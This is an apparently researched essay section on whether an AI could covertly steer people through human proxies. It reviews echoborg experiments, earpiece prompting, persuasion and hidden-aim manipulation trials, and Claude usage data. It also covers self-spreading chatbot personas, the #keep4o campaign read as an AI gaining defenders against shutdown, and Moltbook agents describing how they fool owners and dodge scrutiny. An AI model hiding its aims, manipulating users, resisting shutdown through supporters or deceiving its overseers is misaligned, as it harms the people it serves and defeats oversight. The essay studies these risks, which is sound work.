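Corti and Gillespie's *A truly human interface* (2015) reports three experiments with echoborgs, people who shadow a computer program. Most of the conversations used Cleverbot, a chatbot that builds its replies from past conversations with people online. The shadowers were graduate students in their twenties or aged 30. Speech recognition was then too slow and inaccurate, so when participants spoke, a researcher in the next room typed their words into the chatbot. The researcher also read its replies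 into the shadower's ear.

The first experiment was a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden program and must say which is the person. Forty-one judges typed messages to both for ten minutes. Twenty-one read the replies on a screen. The other 20 heard the replies from two women sitting about six feet away, one speaking for the person and the other for the program, Cleverbot. These judges knew that neither woman was choosing her own words.

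All 21 judges who read the replies identified the person correctly, as did 18 of the 20 who heard them. This difference is small enough to be chance, so human delivery did not help the chatbot pass. It did raise Cleverbot's average rating for seeming human from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 10. The hidden person scored above 8 in both conditions.

In the second experiment, the researcher told 58 people that they would talk with someone who was either passing on a chatbot's words or imitating a chatbot. The words always came from Cleverbot. Of the 30 people who read them on a screen, 19 correctly said that they came from a chatbot. Of the 28 who sat opposite a shadower, only six did, and the other 22 thought she was making up the words herself.

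So even a direct warning about a hidden program did not help most people who were talking to a person face to face. Their task was difficult, though, because Cleverbot's odd answers could also have come from someone imitating a chatbot. An investigator who could choose revealing questions might do better.

The third experiment is the most relevant to covert proxies, because the 41 participants expected an ordinary chat with another volunteer. Cleverbot and two prize-winning chatbots, Mitsuku and Rose, supplied the replies. In interviews afterwards, 14 of the 21 people who read the replies on a screen said they felt they had been talking to a computer or robot, compared with three of the 20 who heard them from a human shadower.

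However, 15 of those 20 suspected that she had been acting or giving scripted answers, though they did not trace her words to a machine. *Offscreen and in the chair next to you* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) lists the terms that participants used most. People who had met the shadower called her "awkward", "shy" and "introverted", while those who had read the text used "computer", "strange" and "robotic".

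For detecting proxies, the 15 participants who suspected a script matter more than the three, because they already doubted that the words were the speaker's own. But participants knew they were in a psychology experiment, which probably made them readier to suspect acting. At a party, they might have taken the same answers for shyness.

The third experiment did not reproduce the higher ratings of the first. Participants gave the chatbots 2.7 out of 10 for seeming human when a person spoke the words and 3.0 when the words appeared on a screen, which is no real difference. They were also less comfortable face to face (3.4 out of 10) than with the screen (5.5), likely because people expect more of someone sitting opposite them, so nonsense from that person is harder to bear.

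### How people deal with nonsense

In a later study, published in 2016 and included in Corti's thesis, Corti and Gillespie looked at what people do when a conversation goes wrong. They had 108 adults talk to Cleverbot for ten minutes, through either a shadower or a screen. Only some of the adults knew that a chatbot was choosing the words. Corti and Gillespie counted how often participants asked for clarification, for example by saying "What?" or repeating a puzzling phrase as a question.

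People tried hardest to make sense of Cleverbot's remarks when they heard them from a person and believed that the words were that person's own. The odds that a participant would ask for clarification after a remark were 32% lower when the words appeared on a screen, and 41% lower when the participant knew about the chatbot. Cleverbot's replies cleared up the confusion after about 22% of these requests, whereas participants' replies did so about 84% of the time when Cleverbot seemed to ask for clarification. Participants often let nonsense pass. One answered "Fair enough" after asking about a strike on the London Underground and receiving a reply about a celestial being with powers of divine intervention.

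People would give a human proxy the same benefit of the doubt, but they would also ask more follow-up questions than they would ask a chatbot on a screen. Cleverbot answered those badly. A current AI model would usually answer them well, so they are much less likely to expose a proxy now than in 2016.

### How far the results reach

The experiments show fairly convincingly that people who meet a stranger rarely suspect a hidden source unprompted. But the conversations lasted only 10 or 20 minutes, and the listeners did not know how the shadower normally talked, whereas the minister has known the adviser for twenty years. Gillespie and Corti suggest that future research test how long someone would take to notice that their romantic partner was shadowing an unfamiliar source.

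The shadowers were also willing helpers who didn't have to keep a secret from friends or repeat anything they would later have to defend. Cleverbot had no goal, so the experiments tested whether a hidden program can go unnoticed, but not whether it can achieve a goal through the person speaking its words.

The chatbots in these experiments were weak, and listeners were uneasy largely because the answers made no sense. A current model would avoid most of that problem, so the experiments may understate how well a scripted proxy could do with strangers today. They provide little evidence about how one would do with friends.

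### Live prompting with modern AI

One study Milgram proposed would have let the shadower choose when to speak for themselves and when to use the source's words. Modern earpiece assistants work similarly. In *LLAMAPIE*, Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025) built one that listens to a conversation and whispers one to three words when the wearer seems to need them. A small language model follows the conversation and predicts at each silence whether help would be useful. If so, a larger model either writes the hint or stays silent if it determines that no help is needed. Both models run on an ordinary Apple laptop chip, so the system needs no internet connection.

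Fifteen people tried speaking an AI's words in mock interviews and trivia conversations. They had three to five minutes to memorise a page on a dense subject, such as quantum mechanics, or on a fictional person's life, and then answered questions about it aloud.

| Help available | Correct answers | Average time before answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 3.3 seconds |
| Whispered hints | 87% | 4.9 seconds |
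| Looking things up in GPT-4o by text | 89% | 13.4 seconds |

The whispered hints were almost as useful as consulting a chatbot openly and added only 1.6 seconds to the usual pause. Five participants also tried asking GPT-4o aloud, which took 11.7 seconds and let everyone hear the question. The wearers rated the hints 2.4 out of 5 for disruption, compared with 4.7 for typing. Their ratings do not show whether the person asking the questions would have noticed anything.

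The test favoured the system because the facts the wearers needed were on a single page. For a more realistic check, Chen and colleagues ran the system on 100 excerpts from recorded practice interviews that career counsellors held with students seeking internships. It offered a hint in about 6% of turns, and GPT-4o rated the hints' usefulness at 3.7 out of 5 on average. The students never heard the hints, so this is only indirect evidence about job interviews. The hints could also appear as text on smart glasses. In a video interview, a candidate could read them off the screen without a special device, though their eye movements might reveal that they were reading.

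The wearer has to build the sentence from hints of this length, so the control falls between scripted and advised. The speech also sounds natural because the phrasing and hesitations are the wearer's own.

Full scripts have become easier too. In the 2015 experiments, the average pause before a reply was four to six seconds, partly because a researcher had to type the reply and then read it aloud. Such a pause is very noticeable after a simple question like "Are you a student?" Chen and colleagues' software takes in speech in pieces of just under a second and processes each one in a few hundredths of a second. It can also write faster than anyone speaks, so a shadower could start on the first phrase while the software was still writing the rest. Including the quarter-second delay from shadowing, a scripted answer could probably begin one or two seconds after the question.

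Newer voice models can replace the typing researcher because they take in speech and answer aloud. ChatGPT's voice mode can now listen and talk at the same time. For *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026), researchers connected a Google Gemini voice model to a clip-on microphone and bone-conduction headphones, which carry sound through the skull and leave the ears open. The participants were openly talking to the AI, but someone shadowing it could use similar equipment.

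These models still miss much of what a voice conveys. In *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, Liberman (2026) discusses a test of four leading systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The researchers who ran it concluded that such systems hear but do not listen. The AI might take a minister's sarcastic "Wonderful" as praise. The adviser would catch the sarcasm but, under strictly scripted control, could respond only with their face. This gives a controller a reason to allow a capable proxy some freedom.

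Speaking or typing a question to the AI during a meeting would attract attention. MIT Media Lab's *AlterEgo*, a wearable device, is meant to avoid this. The user forms words internally, without opening their mouth or visibly moving, and hears the answer by bone conduction. Brecher (2025), in *Alterego supposedly capable of reading thoughts and having conversations without implants*, reported that the device had no release date and that a live demonstration was still to come.

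Chen and colleagues recognise that people could use their assistant to cheat in exams, and suggest that the visible headset would help limit abuse. This is less reassuring given the earlier experiments. Corti and Gillespie's participants sat about six feet from a shadower without noticing the flesh-coloured earpiece, and the teacher who noticed one of Milgram's earpieces readily thought of an innocent explanation.

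## Experiments in which an AI steered what people believed and did

Cleverbot had no goal, but in many later experiments researchers gave an AI a goal and measured how far people moved towards that goal. Most measured opinions, and a few measured actions, such as giving money away, lying for gain or hurting someone. The participants dealt with the AI directly, as the minister's adviser would. The results therefore bear on whether an AI could steer the adviser, but not on whether the adviser could then steer the minister.

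### Changing opinions in one conversation

The largest trials come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and then rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

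The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by nearly 12 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Models moved people by an average of 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as they could, and by 10.6 points when told to rely on facts and evidence.

Extra training also made models more persuasive. The researchers used 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then had it choose among at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn. This raised a small, freely available model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point on average, so an AI might not need to find the adviser's psychological weaknesses. However, the models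 had only survey answers to work from, and tailoring might add more if an AI had years of someone's private messages.

Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but those claims tended to be less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to rely on facts. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, because one model that was told to make things up made more of them but was no more persuasive. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, or by 26 if they initially disagreed, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. Inaccurate claims would be a weakness in a human proxy who advises a minister, because the minister's other staff can check the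 adviser's figures.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to compare newer models with people who tried to persuade strangers by text. Most of the human persuaders could win substantial cash prizes. The debaters among them included four world champions. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

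| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The unrestricted AI wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

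An AI that worked through a person would probably lose some of its advantage in the same way. For example, in a chat the evening before a cabinet meeting, it could give a minister's adviser as many facts as the adviser was willing to read, but the adviser would then have to persuade the minister at the speed of speech. The loss might be smaller than in the experiment, since people speak several times faster than the debaters typed.

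Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. When a larger share of their partner's claims were false, they were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

### When the AI hides its aim

In the political trials, people could usually work out which side their partner was on. The adviser's AI would have more reason to conceal its aim. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied hidden aims in a project called PUPPET, with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had secret instructions to serve its owner, such as by making the user dependent on it or promoting paid products. In others, it had secret instructions that favoured the user, and in the rest it had no hidden aim. Participants rated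 a related belief before and after five to ten exchanges.

Ratings rose by an average of 3.3 points out of 100. Many people's ratings barely changed, while some changed a great deal. The average doesn't measure how well a hidden aim works, because it includes conversations in which the AI had no hidden aim and may combine attempts to push ratings in opposite directions.

In PUPPET, Shen and colleagues applied four existing automated methods for judging manipulation or persuasion to the transcripts. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how much beliefs had changed, and the correlation was just 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4o reached 0.46 when asked to predict the change directly. An auditor who searched the adviser's chat logs for manipulative language could therefore miss the conversations that had changed the adviser's mind.

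Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. The model always had a covert goal of steering people towards one option. For one group, it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. For another, it was instructed only not to deceive. A third group instead read cards slanted in the same way.

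In the policy conversations, the model with manipulative instructions used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies, and the model without such instructions used them in 9%. Both changed beliefs more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but neither was clearly better than the other. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change. On investments, both models beat the cards, and the one with manipulative instructions did better than the other on only one measure. But on health, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

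Shen and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which AI moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. An AI with only a hidden aim was nearly as effective as one with explicit psychological tactics.

An AI can therefore steer people by choosing what to emphasise and what to leave out, without using language that looks manipulative. But the size of the effect varies with the setting. In the DeepMind experiments, Indian participants usually responded differently from British and American ones, so none of these figures necessarily applies to a cabinet office.

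### Changing what people write

Advisers exert much of their influence through memos and briefings, which an AI can shape phrase by phrase. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to express the same opinion in a later survey, and most had not noticed the bias.

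A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), repeated the test with 2,582 people and more serious subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. If someone typed "In my view", the assistant might complete the sentence with a constitutional argument against executions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that users' opinions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted their views. About three-quarters of users thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift.

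These writers come closest to being unknowing proxies of all the people in these experiments. They knew that software was helping them, but most didn't realise that it favoured one side, and they presented the result as their own view. An adviser who drafted a memo about the failing bank with a slanted assistant could pass the slant on to the minister in good faith. But the writers had no expertise to protect and no colleagues to object, so an adviser who had already spent a month on the bank's accounts would probably be harder to persuade.

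### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion is often not enough to make them act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could get people to act, with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes with the AI raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

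Presenting facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signatures the least, by 16 points. A mixture of tactics, including emotional appeals and a series of growing commitments, increased signatures the most, by 24 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with it.

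The much larger body of research on opinions is therefore a poor guide to what an AI could get the adviser to do. If the petition results carry over, the AI would find it easier to get an extra phone call from an adviser who already favours rescuing the bank than from one who opposes it. Human recruiters likewise look for people who already have a motive.

The comparison with professional canvassers also included a test with real money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, each person had chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, or with an AI about a neutral topic. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p, and Claude increased it by about 21p. Claude had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve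 in practice.

The canvassers might have done better in person. The donors also gave up very little, and few people would be ashamed to support the cause. The adviser, by contrast, would risk a career by handing over the regulator's draft report.

Experiments on dishonesty come slightly closer to that kind of request. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Each extra spot they reported was worth 50p, though only one person in ten received the payment. Honest reports would average 3.5.

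| Advice before the report | Average reported roll |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| AI-written, in favour of honesty | 4.00 |
| AI-written, in favour of lying | 4.59 |
| Human-written, in favour of lying | 4.58 |

The people in this table did not know whether a person or an AI had written their advice, and when asked to guess, they did no better than chance. Telling other participants that an AI had written the advice made no difference. Their average after advice to lie was 4.61. The AI was GPT-J, which is far weaker than today's models, and *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) had found much the same with the older GPT-2.

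Since such weak models were enough, the advice probably worked more by making lying seem justifiable to people who were already tempted than by being eloquent. Advice to be honest, which would have cost them money to follow, had no effect. An AI could use the same effect on an adviser who stood to gain from bending a rule. The result is much weaker evidence that an AI could talk someone into acting against their own interests.

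Knowing that an AI is involved can loosen people's standards in another way. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) reverses the roles by having people instruct a machine that can cheat for them. People sought more cheating when they could set a general goal instead of spelling out what the machine should do. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* adds that machines were often more willing than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. An adviser who asked an AI only how to win the minister's agreement might therefore end up following a dishonest plan without having asked for one.

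The most serious act in any of these experiments was giving another person what participants believed were electric shocks. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes a milder version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which either a professor or a humanoid robot told participants to press ten buttons in order. Participants believed that each button gave a stronger shock than the last, up to 150 volts, to someone in the next room, but that person was an actor and received no shocks. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of the 20 people who took orders from the robot pressed all ten buttons, the same number as in the professor's group of 20.

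With 20 people in each group, the true rate of obedience to the robot could be from about 68% to 99%. That range is high, but too wide to show that the robot had as much authority as the professor. The robot also followed the researchers' script in a university experiment, so participants may have been obeying the university rather than the robot. And they could see who was giving the orders. A covert controller would have no institution visibly behind it unless it pretended to speak for one.

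### Whether the influence would last

Even the strongest effects on opinion faded. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked with the newer models, the debaters or the canvassers five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received a new £1. Their earlier conversation, whether with Claude or a canvasser, did not detectably increase the share they gave.

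The conditions also favoured the AI. Participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their attention, whereas the adviser could close the chat at any time. Participants also never had to keep acting on the AI's advice in secret, as a proxy would.

It matters less that persuasion fades if the AI gives its advice just before a decision. An adviser who reads a persuasive case on Wednesday evening and repeats it to the minister on Thursday morning does so while its effect is still near its strongest. The AI can keep influencing decisions this way without permanently changing the adviser's beliefs, provided the adviser keeps coming back, which people already do with chatbots they find useful.

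Months of contact might also add up. Suppose that each conversation shifts the adviser's opinion by s points, and that a share k of the accumulated shift is left when the next conversation begins. The total shift just after a conversation then climbs towards

s / (1 − k)

If each conversation caused a shift of 10 points and 40% of it were left after a month, the total shift from monthly conversations would level off at about 17 points. With weekly conversations it would level off at about 52 points, because roughly 81% would be left after each week. Daily conversations would give more than 300 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The formula only works if every conversation is as effective as the first, and at some point that must stop being true, perhaps because the adviser has already heard the arguments or has caught the AI in a mistake.

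On the other hand, the effect may fade more slowly than the formula implies. If it shrank by 60% every month, only about 1% would be left after five months, but the follow-up found about 15% after five to ten months. The monthly rate and the 15% figure come from different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the effect lasts much longer than the rest.

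*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some evidence that repeated interaction with a biased AI increases people's own bias within a single session. Participants decided 300 times whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and after each decision saw the answer of an AI that the researchers had made biased. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. But judging faces is a low-stakes task, and the participants had no relationship with the AI.

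None of the trials described here tests whether months of personal contact would give an AI lasting influence over someone. Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future research, and Shen and colleagues call for studies of longer relationships in which the AI remembers the user. Reports of people who became deluded after long periods of chatting with an AI are suggestive but lack a comparison group. A trial could follow volunteers for months and see whether they came to trust an AI's advice more or less. Testing whether they would betray an employer for it would be harder because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers cannot ethically cause participants real harm.

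## Records of ordinary use: how far people already hand over words and decisions

Millions of people already talk to an AI in private for months. Their chat logs and public posts have no control group, but they show what people let an AI write or decide for them when no researcher has arranged the conversation.

### What Claude's users hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To keep the conversations private, the researchers had AI models read them. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance to the study, such as requests for coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest and helped summarise groups of similar conversations.

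The ratings cover three kinds of distortion. In reality distortion, the user comes away with false beliefs. If the minister's adviser asked Claude about the failing bank, for example, the adviser might get a wrong idea of the bank's debts. In value judgement distortion, the user lets Claude decide what is right or what matters. The adviser might accept Claude's view that depositors matter more than taxpayers. In action distortion, the user leaves Claude to make choices or write messages that ought to express the user's own values. The adviser might send the minister a recommendation that Claude wrote and the adviser didn't really agree with.

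A chat log seldom shows a user's values or what the user did afterward, so the ratings measure only the potential for each distortion. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

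Severe cases were very rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 17,000 severe cases of the third kind daily at this rate. For actions, "severe" means that someone leaves Claude many decisions across different parts of life, and "moderate" means that someone regularly leaves it a few significant ones. A human proxy need not go beyond the moderate level, because a controller interested in one bank doesn't need the adviser's other decisions. The more relevant figure is therefore probably 1 in 113, or about 0.9%. But that figure counts conversations rather than people, and the most common subject was personal relationships. In Anthropic's breakdown by topic, which combines all three distortions, about 3% of conversations on legal and government matters had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with at least 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle.

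Estimates for the rarest categories are the least certain. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 10,000 conversations as severe for actions, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe cases. Some errors were obvious, such as when a search for users who treated Claude as their master also picked up users who had told Claude to call them master.

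Most action distortion consisted of complete scripts. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote the user's side of a courtship, often over 50 to 100 exchanges. It supplied the exact wording, emojis and timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users appeared to send the text with few changes, then came back to ask what to say next. This is scripted control, and the person receiving the messages presumably thought the user had written them. But the users had asked for the scripts to pursue their own aims, and nothing in the study suggests that Claude had a separate aim.

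Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that people had acted on such conversations. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent romantic interests, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately. The summary, which gives typical phrases rather than exact quotations, includes "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of the messages made arguments worse or got the sender rejected or blocked.

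Signs of actual action distortion appeared in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%). Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief appeared in about 720 (0.048%), and most of those users kept believing it. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regretted a message might never return to tell Claude.

The first figure also leaves out the people who would most resemble a successful proxy. The researchers recognised action distortion largely by the user's regret, so they would probably have missed someone who sent Claude's words to a partner for a year and was pleased with the results. A company's logs also can't show an adviser reading Claude's paragraph aloud in a meeting. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone's reliance grew from week to week.

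Anthropic stresses that Claude did not push these users. They asked for its verdicts and scripts and usually accepted them. The user seemed severely dependent on Claude in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. Some asked whether to shower or eat first, a question similar to the one about breakfast that the whispering earring answers.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to regret what they had done, but not when they had adopted a false belief. The share of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether behaviour had changed or different people had started giving ratings.

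People like these might therefore put up little resistance to a controller, at least in private matters. Consumer chats are weak evidence of whether an adviser would hand over official decisions as readily.

### People who posted for a persona

A smaller group of users went further and acted in public for an AI character. In 2025 Adele Lopez investigated what chatbots were doing with people who had become deluded while using them. She looked through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. She did this by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the research. Most cases began with ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. She found almost none before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, days after OpenAI updated that model.

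In a typical case, a user announced in April that their chatbot had "awakened" as a persona, a character with its own name and manner. By May the user was introducing the persona on forums about AI sentience, usually with a long manifesto the chatbot had written. The user stopped posting about their earlier interests and began posting with the persona as a pair. In June the pair started a project, such as a new forum, a campaign for AI rights or a mystical treatise about spirals. By July the chatbot was writing almost everything the account posted, and some users were copying messages back and forth between two personas. Lopez arranged the stages by month for readability, but their order and speed varied.

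Many of the projects helped the personas spread. Lopez uses "seed" for a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spore" for a longer record from which a user can recreate one particular persona, even on another company's model. She tried a few seeds on GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o, and about half produced roughly the right kind of persona.

These people resemble scripted proxies because they published an AI's words through their own accounts for weeks. Most did so openly, though, often signing posts jointly with the persona. In one less open exchange, two personas switched to base64, a standard encoding that makes text look like random letters and numbers. Their users kept passing the messages along, presumably without knowing what they meant. Lopez decoded them and found, among other things, commitments to non-violence. Anyone else could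 have decoded them in seconds, so the encoding gave little secrecy, but the exchange shows that some people will pass along an AI's messages without being able to read them.

### Objections to calling it parasitism

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, and she thinks most of the personas she saw were parasitic. She originally made this claim more firmly, and one reader asked for the data behind it. She now presents it as her impression.

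Her sample cannot be used to estimate a rate, because she studied people who chose to post in public, often on forums for believers, and could not see how many others had tried the same prompts and lost interest. She guesses that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Even 20,000 would be about 1 in 10,000 of the 190 million people she assumes used ChatGPT daily.

Readers also wanted to see complete conversations, since a strange message is hard to interpret without the prompts that led to it. Some users may have been role-playing, or steering the chatbot towards a story they enjoyed. One critic argued that the model reflects and enlarges the user's own half-formed ideas. Lopez points out that people with very different interests arrived at the same themes, and that some were upset to find what they thought were their own discoveries in other people's posts. This is a good reason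 to look for a cause in the model, but people who share prompts and read the same forums will also start to sound alike. The shared themes also don't show that the model had a plan, and Lopez leaves open whether a word like "trying" applies to the personas.

Another critic thought she had paid too little attention to what the users believed. Someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped in a chat window has an ordinary, even admirable, reason to post on its behalf. The critic compared her account to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build large buildings, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Lopez replied that a relationship can be harmful even when people mean well and consent to it, and that the chatbots had also given users an inflated sense of their own importance. Other readers suspected that many of the users had already felt this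 way beforehand.

The critic's point matters for finding proxies, whoever is right about the harm. If a proxy sincerely believed they were helping a friend, an investigator looking for debts or blackmail might well find neither.

### Spread without a plan

A later argument, which draws on the study of biological parasites, distinguishes the persona from the pattern that spreads. The pattern is a set of ideas and phrases, together with the behaviour they bring out in models and people. If a thousand users post a thousand slightly different prompts, the ones that happen to make readers repost them will become more common, as successful chain letters do, even if no person or AI intended it. A pleasant persona that sincerely wants only friendship could therefore still belong to a pattern that spreads at its users' expense.

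Whether a pattern grows depends largely on r, the average number of new users whom each existing user brings in. If 100 people start, the number of newcomers in the tenth round of copying is

100 × r^10

This is about 260 people if r is 1.1 and about 35 if r is 0.9, so a small change in how readily a model takes up the persona could determine whether the pattern spreads or dies out.

Something like this may have happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Lopez returned to her cases in December 2025 and found about half of them still active. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk thought such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. One commenter concluded that the behaviour came mainly from one model's training, and that the seeds and coded messages were incidental. Under the parasite argument, the personas should split into distinct strains, each suited to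 its own way of spreading, so it would count against the argument if they still looked uniform in late 2026.

If the argument is even partly right, some people who act for an AI have no controller in the usual sense. Investigators could trace the adviser's odd new enthusiasm through a dozen forums and find only other people who share it.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most ChatGPT users. After users protested, the company brought it back within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts that complained about losing the choice of model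 were more likely than other posts to talk about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages may not hold for GPT-4o's users in general.

OpenAI ended the reprieve after about six months, retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with roughly two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. The campaigners valued what they had built up with the model over long use and doubted that its replacements were good enough. They also made specific demands about how OpenAI should handle such changes.

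In the Memetic Cocoon scenario, an AI deliberately builds a movement so that its operators won't dare to switch it off. GPT-4o briefly had such defenders, though there is no clear sign that it planned this. Lopez, who first attributed this to luck, is no longer sure, and expects future models to have learned that the tactic works. Lai and Wu analysed public posts, so they could not tell whether GPT-4o had privately encouraged anyone to protest. A simpler explanation for the protest is that people had paid for a product they liked and the company took it away.

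The campaigners stated openly what they wanted and why, so they were not human proxies. But they show that an AI can gain committed supporters without recruiting them. A controller looking for willing helpers could start with people who have already defended an AI in public.

### What AI agents write about their owners

AI agents also leave public records on Moltbook, a social network where they post and reply to one another. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) searched an archive of 1.08 million posts by 103,408 agents for sentences that made general claims about humans, then had GPT-5.1 classify them. In each ten-day period, 40% to 46% of the claims were negative. Most of the evaluative claims were about competence, and the typical complaint was that humans are slow, miss things or can't check an agent's work.

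In a few posts, agents discuss how to manage the human in charge. One agent describes running its computer's fan at full speed whenever its owner walks into the room. The owner assumes the agent is hard at work on their project, but it is writing jokes for Moltbook or tidying its own memory file. Other agents replied with admiration, and some recommended pausing before answering because people trust slow answers more. Elsewhere, agents describe creating small problems for the owner to fix, offering simulated emotional support and filtering information to avoid scrutiny.

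The posts describe skills that a controller would need, but they are weak evidence that any agent has practised them. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many jokes about looking busy for the boss and stories about rebellious robots, and an owner can tell an agent to act rebellious. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the posts may be stylised or follow an assigned persona. They found the hostile posts by searching for hostile language, so the examples do not show how common such posts are. An agent that meant to deceive its owner would also have good reason not to explain its methods on a public website, and one that writes kindly about humans might still mislead them.

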